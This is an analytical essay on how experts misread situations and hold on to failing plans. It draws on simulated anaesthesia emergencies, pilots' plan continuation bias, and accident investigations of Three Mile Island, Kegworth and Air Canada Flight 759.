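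*Hip fracture or not?* suggests that expertise changes how people classify what they see. Doctors judged whether X-rays showed a broken hip. When fractures were rare, specialists such as radiologists became more reluctant to report one, whereas doctors from other fields, such as paediatricians and dentists, became more willing to. The specialists' adjustment is sensible on average. Someone who called every screening mammogram normal would be right at least 99.6% of the time, and a reader who ignored how rare abnormal cases are would raise many false alarms. But the errors this adjustment adds are all missed fractures. This doesn't show that specialists miss more fractures than other doctors, because they are also better at telling a fracture from a normal hip.

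### Seen and explained away

Michael Bruno, a radiologist at Penn State, told Orenstein that failing to see something is by far the main mistake in the field, and that seeing it but taking it for something else is relatively rare. If so, misrecognition accounts for a small part of radiologists' errors. This is hard to confirm because dismissing a cue and never seeing it usually leave the same record. In one of the studies that Hults and colleagues review, 26 of 40 nursing students looked at the abnormal vital signs of a simulated patient who was losing blood, but did nothing about the problem. Hults and colleagues count this as inattentional blindness, but a student who read the numbers and thought them harmless would have behaved the same way.

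Simulated emergencies in anaesthesia give better evidence, because participants can say what they are thinking as they work. Schwid and O'Donnell (1992), in *APSF Sponsored Simulator Research Aims at Reducing Errors*, describe an experiment with 10 residents, 10 faculty anaesthesiologists and 10 in private practice. The residents had at least a year of anaesthesia training, and the other two groups averaged 7.6 and 8.5 years of experience. Each person treated six computer-simulated patients, four of whom developed an emergency.

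Only 40% of the participants diagnosed one patient's anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The others most often suggested a heart rhythm disorder, a collapsed lung or a heart with electrical activity but no effective pumping. Many assumed that the patient's fast heartbeat meant the anaesthesia was too light, and gave more anaesthetic without checking the blood pressure. They mistook anaphylaxis for a familiar look-alike, because a fast heartbeat is a familiar sign of light anaesthesia. The patient's dangerously low blood pressure could have corrected this mistake. These participants were satisfied with their interpretation and didn't look for that cue, which is different from overlooking it or explaining it away.

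*Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* (1992) reports that 63% of participants made fixation errors across the emergencies, keeping to a plan that no longer fitted the cues. Participants who gathered more information during the anaphylaxis case diagnosed it more often. The information may have helped them correct their first reading, or better clinicians may gather more of it.

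The 63% combines all three groups, so it can't show whether experience made fixation more or less likely. One case allows a clearer comparison. The breathing tube had gone into the patient's oesophagus instead of the windpipe, and the main sign of this is that the patient breathes out no carbon dioxide. All 20 experienced anaesthesiologists recognised the problem, but two of the 10 residents did not. Both had noticed the missing carbon dioxide, but one attributed it to severe bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways, and the other to a broken monitor. The difference favours the experienced group, but with only two errors it could easily be due to chance.

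DeAnda and Gaba (1991), in *Role of experience in the response to simulated critical incidents*, also found no sign of a reversal when they compared eight experienced anaesthesiologists with 19 trainees. The experienced group tended to react faster, although not significantly faster than second-year residents, and still made errors. The study timed how long people took to detect and correct each problem, so it does not show how soon anyone reached a wrong reading.

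### Three forms of fixation

Anaesthesiologists commonly sort fixation errors into three forms, which Ortega and Nasrullah (2019), in *On Reducing Fixation Errors*, define.

- **"This and only this"**: the person considers only one explanation. A team had put a breathing tube through a patient's nose for oral surgery and then found it hard to inflate his lungs. They blamed bronchospasm and never considered that the tube might have kinked. He died from lack of oxygen.
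- **"Everything but this"**: the person never considers the correct explanation. A boy's heart stopped after he received intravenous nutrition containing ten times the prescribed amount of potassium. The team trying to resuscitate him did not think of potassium.
- **"Everything is okay"**: the person does not accept that there is a problem. The resident who blamed the carbon dioxide monitor is an example.

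The categories overlap, and they relate to misrecognition in different ways. The team that blamed bronchospasm also considered "everything but" a kinked tube. Blaming bronchospasm is clearly misrecognition, and so is mistaking an emergency for a normal patient with a broken monitor. But a team can also try several explanations, miss the correct one and never settle on a familiar type. In the potassium case, Ortega and Nasrullah don't describe what the team believed or which signs of high potassium it had, so the problem may have been missing information more than a misreading.

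Explaining a cue away is sometimes right, because monitors do fail and a doctor who abandoned a well-supported diagnosis over every odd reading would treat patients badly. Dismissing cues one at a time can lead to error, because someone who judges each reading separately will find a false alarm about as believable the third time as the first. But if each of three odd readings has a one in ten chance of being a false alarm, and the causes are independent, the chance that all three are false is one in a thousand.

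### Following a diagnosis as it changes

Jenny Rudolph studied how people revise a diagnosis, or fail to, by observing 39 advanced anaesthesia residents in a simulated operating room and tracking what they said and did. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) summarises the results. Each resident took over the care of a 29-year-old woman having her appendix removed, whose oxygen level then began to fall. Mucus had partly blocked the breathing tube. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung and too little muscle relaxant were all plausible explanations, but each conflicted with some of the evidence.

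Rudolph sorted the residents into four groups.

| | Residents | Solved the problem | Diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite | Different treatment steps per diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| "Vagabonds" | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

The fixated residents quickly reached a plausible but wrong diagnosis. They briefly considered others but kept returning to the first, often repeating the same treatment and interpreting the results as further support for their diagnosis. The vagabonds moved from one diagnosis to the next without testing any of them properly. Rudolph formed the groups from this behaviour, so they should differ on the last three columns. It is more informative that only residents who worked through the steps for a diagnosis, and then dropped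 it if those steps failed, unblocked the tube. Rudolph attributes the failures to limits in reflection and communication, not to a lack of technical knowledge, in her dissertation *Into the big muddy and out again* (2003).

Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2007), in *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking*, turned these observations into a mathematical model. Let P be how plausible the current diagnosis seems, from 0 to 1, and C how well the evidence so far supports it, from 0 (it contradicts the diagnosis) to 1 (it confirms it). The doctor's new assessment is

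w·C + (1 − w), where w = (1 − P)^k

and the doctor's belief moves gradually towards that value. The weight w is how much the evidence counts. It shrinks as the diagnosis becomes more plausible, and k sets how fast. The following values come from putting mostly contrary evidence, C = 0.3, into the formula.

| New assessment | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor half convinced (P = 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
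| Doctor nearly sure (P = 0.9) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

With k = 0, the doctor follows the evidence. With k = 1, the new assessment is P + C·(1 − P), which can never be lower than the earlier assessment, P, and any evidence that isn't completely contrary makes the doctor more convinced. The chess players who kept looking back at the squares of a familiar mate seem to have reinforced their first idea in a similar way, although it affected where they looked rather than how they interpreted what they saw.

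In the model, a doctor gets new evidence only by taking further treatment steps, so repeating the same step leaves C unchanged. Having no commitment to a diagnosis is a poor remedy in the model, because someone who gives up a diagnosis at the first contrary sign never takes enough steps to learn whether it was right. The vagabonds behaved this way, and they outnumbered the fixated residents. Morrison and colleagues conclude that a little fixation is useful.

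They suggest that inexperienced people are at greater risk of becoming vagabonds, because they interpret cues more slowly and with less confidence. If that is right, experience could make people more likely both to solve the problem and to fixate, because fewer would become vagabonds. The study can't test this, because all 39 participants were advanced residents and k was not measured. Running the blocked-tube scenario with first-year residents and senior anaesthesiologists would test it directly. Recordings of what participants said would also show which group settled on a wrong diagnosis sooner.

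## Why do experienced crews carry on with a plan after conditions change?

Pilots can hold on to a plan after conditions change, just as the fixated anaesthesiologists held on to a diagnosis. Pilots call this plan continuation bias "press-on-itis". It can occur without misrecognition, because a crew can understand the situation correctly and still continue with the plan.

Both may have happened in one cockpit in March 2000, when Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 overran the runway at Burbank, California. Berman and Dismukes (2006) describe the accident in *Pressing the Approach*. Air traffic control had brought the Boeing 737 in high and fast. At 1,000 feet, where company procedures required a steady approach, the plane was more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the desired rate. The first officer saw that the approach was outside the limits, but said nothing because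 the captain was doing all he could to correct it. The captain said afterwards that he had no idea the speed was so high. If both accounts are accurate, the first officer read the situation correctly and went along with the landing, while the captain misread at least part of it.

Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, similarly distinguish misjudging a situation from choosing the wrong response to it. Their first category is broader than misrecognition because it includes underestimating the danger or the time available. A captain who knows that a storm is over the airport but thinks it is mild has misjudged the risk. This is misrecognition only if the captain mistakes the storm for a familiar kind, such as one that crews routinely fly through.

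### The NASA review of 19 accidents

The most detailed study of the bias in airline crews is *The Limits of Expertise*, by Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos (2006). They reviewed the 19 US airline accidents from 1991 to 2000 that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, attributed mainly to crew error. For each accident, they asked why any airline crew, knowing only what this crew knew at the time, might have done the same. Asking this limits hindsight bias. They also reasoned that nobody can be certain why particular pilots made an error, but that researchers can work out what makes pilots in general vulnerable to it.

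Plan continuation bias was apparent in at least nine of the 19 accidents. Workload also often built on itself, as one problem left less time to deal with the next. But in 12 accidents, the crew had only a few seconds to respond to something unexpected, such as a false stall warning just after take-off. Those crews had a different problem from crews who continued with a plan for many minutes as conditions got worse.

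Berman and Dismukes conclude that almost all experienced pilots would be vulnerable to similar errors in the same circumstances. This is an informed judgement that their review did not test. They did not examine matching flights that ended safely, and they acknowledge that little data exists on how typical the accident crews' actions were. They also assumed that the crews were competent and did not compare experienced crews with inexperienced ones, so the review could not show whether experienced crews are more likely to carry on with a plan.

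### American Airlines Flight 1420

Flight 1420 left Dallas/Fort Worth for Little Rock, Arkansas, on 1 June 1999, more than two hours late. In *Human Error or System Error*, Dismukes (2009) gives the sequence of cues and responses.

| Time | What the crew learned | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 22:54 | The airline's dispatcher reported thunderstorms to the left and right but said Little Rock was clear, and suggested hurrying. | Judged from radar that the storms were about 15 miles from the airport and that there was time to land. |
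| 23:39 | The controller reported a wind shift and, 13 seconds later, an alert giving different winds at three places on the airfield. | Asked to land from the other end of the runway, to suit the new wind. |
| Next few minutes | The turn for the new approach pointed the aircraft's radar away from the airport for seven minutes. | Tried to hurry a visual approach and beat the storm. |
| 23:44 | The airport disappeared from view. | Asked for an instrument approach with a tight turn. The route led deeper into the storm. |
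| 23:47 | The controller reported wind from 350 degrees at 30 knots, gusting to 45. | The first officer read this back as 030 degrees at 45 knots, and the controller did not correct him. |
| 23:50 | The runway vanished in heavy rain, then reappeared shortly before landing. | Landed. |

The first officer had also forgotten to arm the spoilers, wing panels that help an aircraft brake after landing. The aircraft left the runway at high speed and crashed, killing 11 people, including the captain.

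The decision at 22:54 was reasonable because the crew could not have known whether they or the storm would arrive first. By 23:39 there were signs that the storm had reached the airport, but they came in fragments. The wind alert alone contained nine pieces of information. Berman and Dismukes suggest that the crew still expected to arrive ahead of the storm, which made them less sensitive to signs that it was already there. If so, they misrecognized a storm at the airport as a storm near it.

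That explanation fits the last six minutes less well. The crew had lost sight of the airport and were flying through the storm, so they can hardly have thought the storm was still some distance away. They discussed whether the wind was within legal limits for landing, but never discussed abandoning the approach. Dismukes calls this a striking example of plan continuation bias.

The misheard wind report shows how the two can combine. Runway 4R points roughly towards 40 degrees, so wind from 350 degrees would have come from 50 degrees to one side. In a 45-knot gust, the crosswind would have been about 45 × sin 50°, or 34 knots. The first officer read back a wind only 10 degrees off the runway's direction, which would have given a crosswind of about 8 knots, within limits. If the crew believed the readback, they were missing a strong reason to change their plan.

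Fatigue is another possible explanation, because both pilots had been awake for more than 16 hours. They also had fewer options by the end, because a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away) would have taken place in the middle of the thunderstorm. The first officer thought about telling the captain to go around, but if he did, nobody heard him.

### Why a plan outlasts the conditions it suited

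On Flight 1420, the information for the plan was clearer than the information against it. The dispatcher gave a simple message with a recommendation, whereas the wind reports kept changing and were hard to combine. Orasanu and Martin suggest that crews need substantial evidence to change a plan they are already carrying out, partly because they have to justify the cost of diverting. Ambiguous evidence makes that cost hard to justify. The mathematical model of diagnosis described earlier similarly gives contrary evidence less weight as a diagnosis comes to seem more plausible.

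Gradual change makes the evidence even harder to notice. If visibility falls by a tenth every minute, a pilot who compares the view with that of a minute earlier will see little change, but after ten minutes only about a third of the original visibility remains. Each stage may also resemble many earlier approaches that ended normally, so an exemplar model would keep classifying the approach as normal until the differences became large.

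Crews with a high workload have little attention left for asking whether the plan will still work. Continuing a difficult approach adds more work, which makes them even less likely to review the plan. Dismukes points out that crews most need to think strategically when they are least able to. Well-learned tasks take less attention, so practice should help, and workload is not an obvious reason to expect experienced pilots to do worse than beginners.

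Being close to the destination may also strengthen the bias. Orasanu, Fischer and Davison (2002), in *Risk Perception*, cite radar data showing that pilots were more likely to fly through thunderstorms rather than around them as they got nearer to the airport. This could reflect reluctance to give up a nearly completed task, but an aircraft close to the runway also has less room to go around a storm and still land.

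Of the proposed causes, past success gives the clearest reason to expect experienced pilots to continue more often than less experienced ones. Berman and Dismukes think pilots who repeatedly deviate from procedures without harm unconsciously come to accept greater risks. Suppose continuing in certain conditions causes an accident once in 10,000 times. A pilot who has done it 100 times has a 99% chance of never having had an accident. This record may convince the pilot that continuing is safe, but it is very weak evidence, because even if the risk were 3 in 100, there would be about a 5% chance of 100 successes in a row.

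### Three quarters of what?

Papers on plan continuation bias often cite the figure that about three quarters of pilots' "tactical decision errors" were decisions to continue with the original plan. The NTSB reviewed 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 to which crews had contributed, and identified 51 tactical decision errors in 25 of them. NASA researchers, not the NTSB, calculated the three-quarters figure when they re-examined those errors. It appears in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making: Bad Decisions or Bad Luck?* (Martin, Davison and colleagues, 1998).

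The figure is therefore a share of errors, not of accidents. Orasanu and colleagues later wrote that tactical decision errors contributed to about two thirds of the accidents and that "about three-quarters of these" were continuation errors, which a reader could easily take to mean three quarters of the accidents.

The NTSB's definition of a tactical decision error also included failing to change a course of action in response to a signal to do so, so it is not surprising that most of the errors were decisions to continue. The figure is the share of errors in this category that were decisions to continue, not how often pilots continue when they should not.

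Half of the captains in the 37 accidents had at least 14,000 flight hours, so experience does not prevent serious accidents. Without equivalent figures for captains on ordinary flights, the data can't show whether experience made captains more or less likely to continue with a plan.

### Incident reports and flight hours

Incident reports include many flights that ended safely, so they provide a broader sample than accident reports. Burian, Orasanu and Hitt (2000) analysed 276 weather incident reports in *Weather-Related Decision Errors*. Pilots' flight hours, poor visibility and conflict within the crew were related to plan continuation errors, and the relevant factors differed between types of operation, such as airline and private flying.

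The link with flight hours is not in itself evidence for a reversal, because pilots with more hours could be either more or less likely to continue. Inexperienced pilots might continue because they don't recognise dangerous weather, while experienced pilots might continue because they have got through similar weather before. If both happened, the two groups could continue at the same rate for different reasons.

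According to Orasanu and colleagues, 35% of weather-related incident reports from private and charter pilots described continuation errors. In about two thirds of those reports, the pilots said they should have done something differently. A separate analysis of bad-weather accidents in the same kinds of flying found continuation errors in 62%. The odds of a continuation error were therefore about three times as high in the accidents as in the incidents. This is only tentative evidence that continuing is dangerous, because different researchers coded the two sets, and those coding the accidents knew that the flights had ended badly. Incident reports also come only from pilots who chose to write one.

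An Australian Transport Safety Bureau study of 491 accident and incident reports grouped pilots by what they did rather than by whether they crashed. It compared pilots who flew on into bad weather with those who made a precautionary landing and those who avoided the weather in some other way. It found few significant differences between the groups, which is a reason to doubt that pilots who continue are a distinct type, whether novice or veteran.

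### Walmsley and Gilbey's experiments

Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey ran three experiments on how pilots judge weather when flying by sight. Walmsley's doctoral thesis, *Flights into Deteriorating Weather Conditions* (2016), reports them in full. All three used online questionnaires, and pilots with more than 1,000 flight hours counted as experts.

In the first experiment, 201 pilots read a weather forecast and then estimated the cloud height and visibility in a simulated cockpit view. The view always showed the same weather, but some forecasts predicted better weather than others.

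| | After a good forecast | After a poor forecast | Actual conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated cloud height | 2,468 feet | 1,756 feet | 2,500 feet |
| Estimated visibility | 15.5 km | 11.5 km | 16 km |

The forecast clearly influenced what pilots thought they saw. Walmsley argues that an outdated good forecast could therefore lead a pilot to continue into bad weather. But pilots' estimates were almost exactly right after a good forecast and much too cautious after a poor one. The experiment had no group without a forecast, so it can't show how much each forecast shifted the estimates. It also never showed pilots weather much worse than forecast, which is the dangerous case.

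The forecast affected experts' visibility estimates more than novices', but there was no sign of such a difference for cloud height. In *Sorry to say, but your pilot’s decisions are likely just as irrational*, a summary of the published work, Fradera (2016) describes the experts as "especially prone" to this influence, although this is true only of their visibility estimates. Experts also rated it safer to continue, by about one point on a nine-point scale. That wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the weather in the view was well above the legal minimum for flying by sight.

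The second experiment tested whether pilots look for evidence against continuing. In each of five scenarios, 278 pilots chose which of three observations was most useful for deciding whether they could safely continue. Two observations supported continuing and one counted against it. Experts chose the contrary observation an average of 1.48 times out of five and novices 1.86 times, a barely significant difference (p = 0.046). Choosing at random would give an average of 1.67, and neither group differed reliably from that. Novices did better than experts only if the contrary observation was always the right choice. In one scenario, the contrary observation was that a dark cloud might produce heavy rain at any time, but a pilot could reasonably have preferred to know that the cloud ahead was high enough to fly under.

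In the third experiment, 300 pilots judged other pilots' decisions to fly. Some read that the flight had ended well, some that it had ended badly, and the rest did not learn the outcome. The information available before take-off was the same, but pilots rated the decision as worse and the flight as riskier when the outcome was bad. They were also more willing to make the same flight themselves after reading that it had gone well. Experts and novices showed this effect about equally. The result supports the idea that pilots learn the wrong lesson from lucky flights, and suggests that experience does not prevent this.

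These experiments provide fairly good evidence that experts are no better protected than novices, but only weak evidence that they are less protected. None of the pilots was flying during the experiments, and the experiments did not measure how quickly anyone reached a judgement.

### What pilots do in simulators

Simulators let researchers observe the decision itself. In *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather* (Wiegmann and Goh, 2000), 32 pilots flew a simulated cross-country route. After about 45 minutes, the weather fell below the legal minimum for flying by sight, and the pilots had five minutes to decide whether to divert. The best predictors of their choice were how accurately they estimated the visibility, how highly they rated their own skill and judgement, and how often they took risks.

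The importance of visibility estimates suggests that some pilots continued because they misread the weather. However, the pilots estimated visibility after the simulation, so those who continued might have remembered the weather as better than it was to justify their decision. The study also can't show what experts would do, because the pilots had a median of only 60 flight hours and none was qualified to fly by instruments.

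*Effects of distance flown on pilot decision making* (2024) provides more relevant evidence on experience. Thirty-six licensed pilots each made two simulated flights, and they broke the rules for flying by sight on 42% of the flights. Having already flown further made pilots more likely to continue under lowering cloud along a coast, but the study reports no such effect in its other scenario, where cloud built up beneath the aircraft over mountains. The pilots who continued perceived the risks differently, tolerated more risk, and tended to fly more often and be better qualified.

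This is the clearest sign in these studies that more experienced pilots may continue with a plan more often. Experience may not be the cause, since bold people might fly more and gain more qualifications. The greater tolerance of risk also suggests that some pilots saw the danger and accepted it, in which case they continued without misrecognizing the situation.

Accident data point in the other direction. The magazine *Flying* describes an NTSB comparison in which pilots who had accidents in bad weather generally had fewer flight hours, and were less likely to be qualified to fly by instruments, than pilots who flew in similar conditions without an accident. Both findings could be true if experienced pilots continue more often but are better at getting out of trouble. Udo-Imeh, in *Dimensions of Pilot Experience and their Contribution to Adverse Weather Decision Making*, considers it unclear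 whether any kind of experience affects accident risk in actual bad weather, partly because nearly all the research has used simulators.

### When continuing is reasonable

Many decisions to continue may not be errors. Smith, Jamieson and Curtis (2013), in *Why Do We Forgo the Go-Around?*, report that crews continue with 97% of unstable approaches, which are those outside the limits for speed, descent or position. Most of these landings end safely.

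This also makes it hard to learn much from the share of accidents that involve continuing. If continuing an unstable approach added no risk, 97% of the accidents that followed unstable approaches would still involve a crew that had continued. Judging the risk requires comparing how often continuing leads to an accident with how often the alternative does. Orasanu and Martin concede in a note that we cannot know how often pilots continued in very similar circumstances without harm.

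A high success rate does not make continuing reasonable either, because an accident costs far more than a diversion. If money were the only consideration, continuing would make sense when

(risk if continuing − risk if diverting) × cost of an accident < cost of diverting

For example, if an accident costs $200 million and a diversion costs $20,000, continuing is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident. If continuing caused two extra accidents in every 10,000 flights, it would succeed 99.98% of the time, but the added risk would be twice the break-even level. No pilot could learn this from personal experience, which is one argument for airlines setting limits in advance.

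To judge whether crews continue too often, researchers would need data on all flights that met similar conditions, including those that ended normally. Radar and flight recorders could supply much of this data. Dismukes cites an analysis of 16,000 airline approaches in which about 1% arrived too high or too fast and landed without becoming stable. For each flight, researchers would need to know what information the crew had available at the time, whether they continued and what happened next. Because accidents are rare, researchers would also have to count near misses, such as landings that used almost the whole runway. They would need the same information about crews who diverted or went around, since those choices carry risks too.

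If the data included the pilots' flight hours, researchers could compare experienced and inexperienced crews in the same conditions. If experienced crews continued more often but had no more near misses per continued approach, their confidence might reflect skill. More near misses would suggest that past success had misled them. Neither result would show whether they had misread the conditions or understood them and continued anyway. To find out, researchers would have to pause a simulator as the weather worsened and ask the pilots what they thought was happening.

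## What do accident investigations show about misread emergencies?

The crew of Flight 1420 may have misjudged the storm, or they may have understood it and landed anyway. There is much less doubt that people misread the situation at Three Mile Island in 1979, Kegworth in 1989 and San Francisco in 2017, because their actions make sense only if they did. The Kegworth crew shut down their one working engine and the San Francisco crew lined up to land on a row of waiting airliners, which neither crew would have done knowingly.

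### Three Mile Island

The reactor that failed at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 was a pressurised water reactor, which keeps the water around its fuel at such high pressure that it doesn't boil. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds water with steam above it, regulates the pressure. The operators had no gauge for the amount of water around the fuel, so they inferred it from the water level in the pressuriser. This normally works, because extra water in the system pushes the level up.

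At about 4 a.m., the pumps that supplied the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened to let out steam, and the reactor shut down automatically, all within seconds and as designed. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level there rose even though the reactor was losing water.

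The operators took the high level to mean that the system had too much water. They had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without the steam cushion a small disturbance can cause a damaging surge in pressure. Emergency pumps had started adding water automatically after about two minutes. Less than three minutes later, the operators cut the flow sharply.

Pressure was the cue that distinguished a leak from an overfull system, in which it should have been high. A technical superintendent who reached the control room within an hour told the presidential commission investigating the accident that he had never seen a high level together with low pressure, because the two had always moved together. He realised that the situation was very unusual but did not work out that there was a leak.

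Another sign was the hot pipe leading from the relief valve, but the operators expected the heat because a valve there had been leaking before the accident. A lamp on the control panel had also gone out. They took this to mean that the relief valve was shut, but the lamp showed only that the electrical signal to open the valve had stopped.

The operators had plenty of time to find the leak, since the valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. A supervisor who had recently arrived for the next shift got the backup valve closed, which stopped the leak. By then the fuel was badly damaged, and about half of the core eventually melted. The superintendent had also come in from outside and had missed the leak, so a fresh perspective alone doesn't explain the supervisor's success.

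The operators would have known what to do if someone had told them the valve was open, so this was misrecognition by the rough test described earlier. But the accident was also partly a failure of training, because they didn't know that a leak at the top of the pressuriser can raise its water level.

### Kegworth

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing on its way to Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The crew shut down the right engine, which was working normally. *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) gives the official account. Its timings are unusually exact because the flight recorders survived.

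| Time since the vibration began | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The aircraft shuddered and the crew smelled burning. Within two seconds, the left engine's vibration gauge reached its maximum. |
| 8 seconds | The commander disconnected the autopilot and took control. |
| 19 seconds | The first officer had begun to say "left", then said the trouble was in the right engine. The commander told him to throttle it back, and the shuddering stopped. |
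| 43 seconds | The commander ordered a shutdown, then decided to wait. |
| 2 minutes 7 seconds | The first officer cut off fuel to the right engine. |
| 7 minutes 23 seconds | The commander began to review what had happened, but radio messages interrupted him. |
| 14 minutes 58 seconds | The crew increased power on the left engine, and its vibration returned to the maximum. |
| 18 minutes 44 seconds | The left engine lost power. The commander immediately called for a restart of the right one. |
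| 19 minutes 38 seconds | The aircraft hit the ground about 900 metres short of the runway. |

Of the 126 people on board, 47 died.

The crew's first mistake is hard to classify. Their training had never combined heavy vibration, shuddering and a smell of burning. They correctly treated the situation as a serious engine failure but chose the wrong engine. The first officer could not remember afterwards what he had seen on the instruments. Trimble suggests that he may have looked during six seconds when the left engine's readings were fairly steady, or may have found the instruments hard to interpret.

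The commander later said he had thought the smoke was coming from the passenger cabin, which he believed got most of its air from the right engine. That reasoning would have worked fairly well on other aircraft he had flown, but on this one the left engine also supplied some of the cabin's air. If he did reason this way, he applied a familiar pattern to an aircraft it didn't fit. The investigators doubted he had time to and thought he more likely trusted the first officer.

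Misrecognition is much clearer in what followed. When the crew throttled back the right engine, the noise and shuddering stopped, and the commander thought the smoke and smell lessened. The situation now looked like an ordinary engine failure that the crew had dealt with correctly. They had practised the next step, shutting down the engine, many times, because virtually every engine problem in the simulator had ended that way.

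The shuddering stopped because the crew disconnected the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, just before they pulled back the right engine's lever. The damaged left engine could not sustain the power the autothrottle had been setting, so the airflow through it repeatedly broke down. When the crew disconnected the autothrottle, it happened to have reduced the left engine's power setting slightly, and leaving the left lever there allowed the engine to recover.

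In *When Mental Models Go Wrong* (2004), Besnard, Greathead and Baxter use Kegworth as an example of a "co-occurrence", in which an event follows an action just as the person expected, but for a different reason, and so strengthens a false belief. The Kegworth crew partly caused the coincidence themselves by disconnecting the autothrottle to throttle back an engine. The shuddering might well have stopped whichever engine they had chosen. Trimble considers throttling back the right engine a reasonable test without clear instrument readings, provided the crew then tried the left one as well.

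The left engine's vibration gauge was the distinguishing cue. It stayed at its maximum for about three minutes, but neither pilot noticed. Its pointer was a small light close to a brighter set of digits in the same colour, and the gauge had no warning. Older vibration gauges had performed poorly, and many pilots who had flown with them had learned to disregard them. The commander seems to have known about the older gauges, but nobody had told him how much better the new ones were.

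Distrust of the gauge would matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a pilot has no idea which engine is faulty and thinks the shuddering is 18 times as likely to stop if he throttles back the faulty one. When it stops, he should be 95% sure that he chose correctly. He then sees that the other engine's vibration gauge is at its maximum, as it always would be if that engine were damaged. If he believes a healthy engine gives that reading once in 1,000 times, his confidence should fall to about 2%. If he distrusts the gauge and believes this happens one time in five, he should still be 78% sure.

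A pilot who distrusted the gauge could therefore have looked at it and continued to misread the emergency. The fingerprint analysts had similarly learned to disregard thickened ridges. But distrust can't be the whole explanation, because the first officer, who had never worked on jets with the older gauges, also missed the signal.

The vibration reading had fallen by the time the commander began his review, so even an uninterrupted review might not have revealed the mistake. Many passengers and three cabin attendants had seen flames or sparks from the left engine. Some passengers were puzzled when the commander announced trouble with the right engine, but none told the crew. The left engine's failure revealed the mistake 54 seconds before the crash, when there was too little time to restart the right engine.

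### San Francisco

Shortly before midnight on 7 July 2017, Air Canada Flight 759 had clearance to land on Runway 28R at San Francisco. Runway 28L, parallel to it on the left, was closed and dark. Taxiway C, on the right, held four airliners waiting to take off. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the captain had about 20,000 flight hours and had landed at the airport "lots of times", always with both runways lit. The first officer had 10,000 hours and had flown in two nights earlier, landing 18 minutes before the left runway closed.

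The pilots expected to see two lit runways and to land on the right-hand one. The two lit strips ahead were the correct runway and, to its right, a taxiway. An early National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, quoted in Fortune (2017), found that both pilots believed the lit runway on their left was 28L. They followed a rule that had always worked, choosing the strip on the right, so they headed for the taxiway.

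Several cues distinguished the runway from the taxiway. Runway 28R had a 2,400-foot array of approach lights, white lights along its edges and centre, and green lights at its threshold. It was 200 feet wide, compared with 75 feet for the taxiway. A flashing white X marked the closed runway. The runway's radio guidance would also have shown the crew that they were off to one side, but the first officer had missed the step of tuning it in. This was the only approach in the airline's database for the aircraft that required manual tuning, so normal routine would not have prompted him.

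The NTSB found that the pilots were unaware of the closure because they had reviewed the notices to crews poorly. *Crew Lack of Awareness Cited in SFO Taxiway Overflight Incident*, also from the Flight Safety Foundation, adds that the NTSB thought the notices themselves didn't make the closure's importance clear. Air Canada instead blamed inadequate lighting on the runway and construction next to it, according to ABC7 News' *Air Canada issues new report on dramatic near miss at SFO* (2018). Both explanations could be right, since expectations have more influence when the cues against them are weak.

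Fatigue may also have mattered. It was nearly 3 a.m. in Toronto, where the pilots had started work about ten hours earlier.

At 300 feet, the crew saw lights across what they took to be the runway and asked the controller to confirm that they could land. The controller replied correctly that nobody else was on Runway 28R, but the aircraft was not lined up with it. The crew's question shows that they had noticed something wrong. As at Kegworth, however, they received apparent confirmation that did not test their interpretation, because the controller had confirmed only that the runway was clear, not that they were heading for it.

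The crew began to climb 20 seconds after asking the question. The aircraft had already passed over the first airliner at 100 feet, and it came within about 60 feet of the ground over the second. Both pilots later said things had not looked right. The first officer had not identified the taxiway, but he called for a go-around because he could not make sense of what he saw. Like the firefighter who left the burning house without knowing about the basement fire, the crew escaped by acting on an anomaly they couldn't explain.

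The pilots may have had help noticing their error. Two seconds before the engines' power increased, a pilot on the taxiway said over the radio that the aircraft was lined up with the taxiway, and at about the same time another crew switched on their lights. The controller's instruction to go around came after the climb had begun, so it did not correct the error. The cockpit voice recording might have shown what did, but later recording had overwritten it before the airline realised how serious the event was.

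### Selection and hindsight

Four minutes before the Air Canada flight, a Boeing 737 had landed correctly on the same runway. Its crew told investigators that the taxiway lights had made the taxiway look like a runway, but that their navigation guidance had reduced the confusion. Investigators asked them only because of the near miss that followed. Cases in which people recognize the situation correctly are rarely recorded, so a collection of accidents cannot show how often experienced people misread such situations.

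The accident at Three Mile Island had a little-known precedent at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open in September 1977. The operators there also saw the pressuriser level rise and cut back the emergency water, but they discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been running at low power and was not damaged. Both crews made much the same initial mistake, but only Three Mile Island became a famous accident. The Kegworth flight could also have ended differently, since another minute of power from the left engine would probably have got it to the runway.

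Accidents therefore overrepresent misreadings that people failed to correct or that coincided with bad luck. This makes misreadings seem to last longer than they typically do, and it can make an early mistake seem more decisive than it was.

Accident investigations also provide no comparison with novices, because airlines do not crew passenger jets with student pilots alone and reactor operators need a licence. Suppose experienced crews misread 20 out of 1,000 emergencies that resemble familiar ones. Accident files could contain all 20, and they would look the same whether novices would have misread 10 of the 1,000 or 400.

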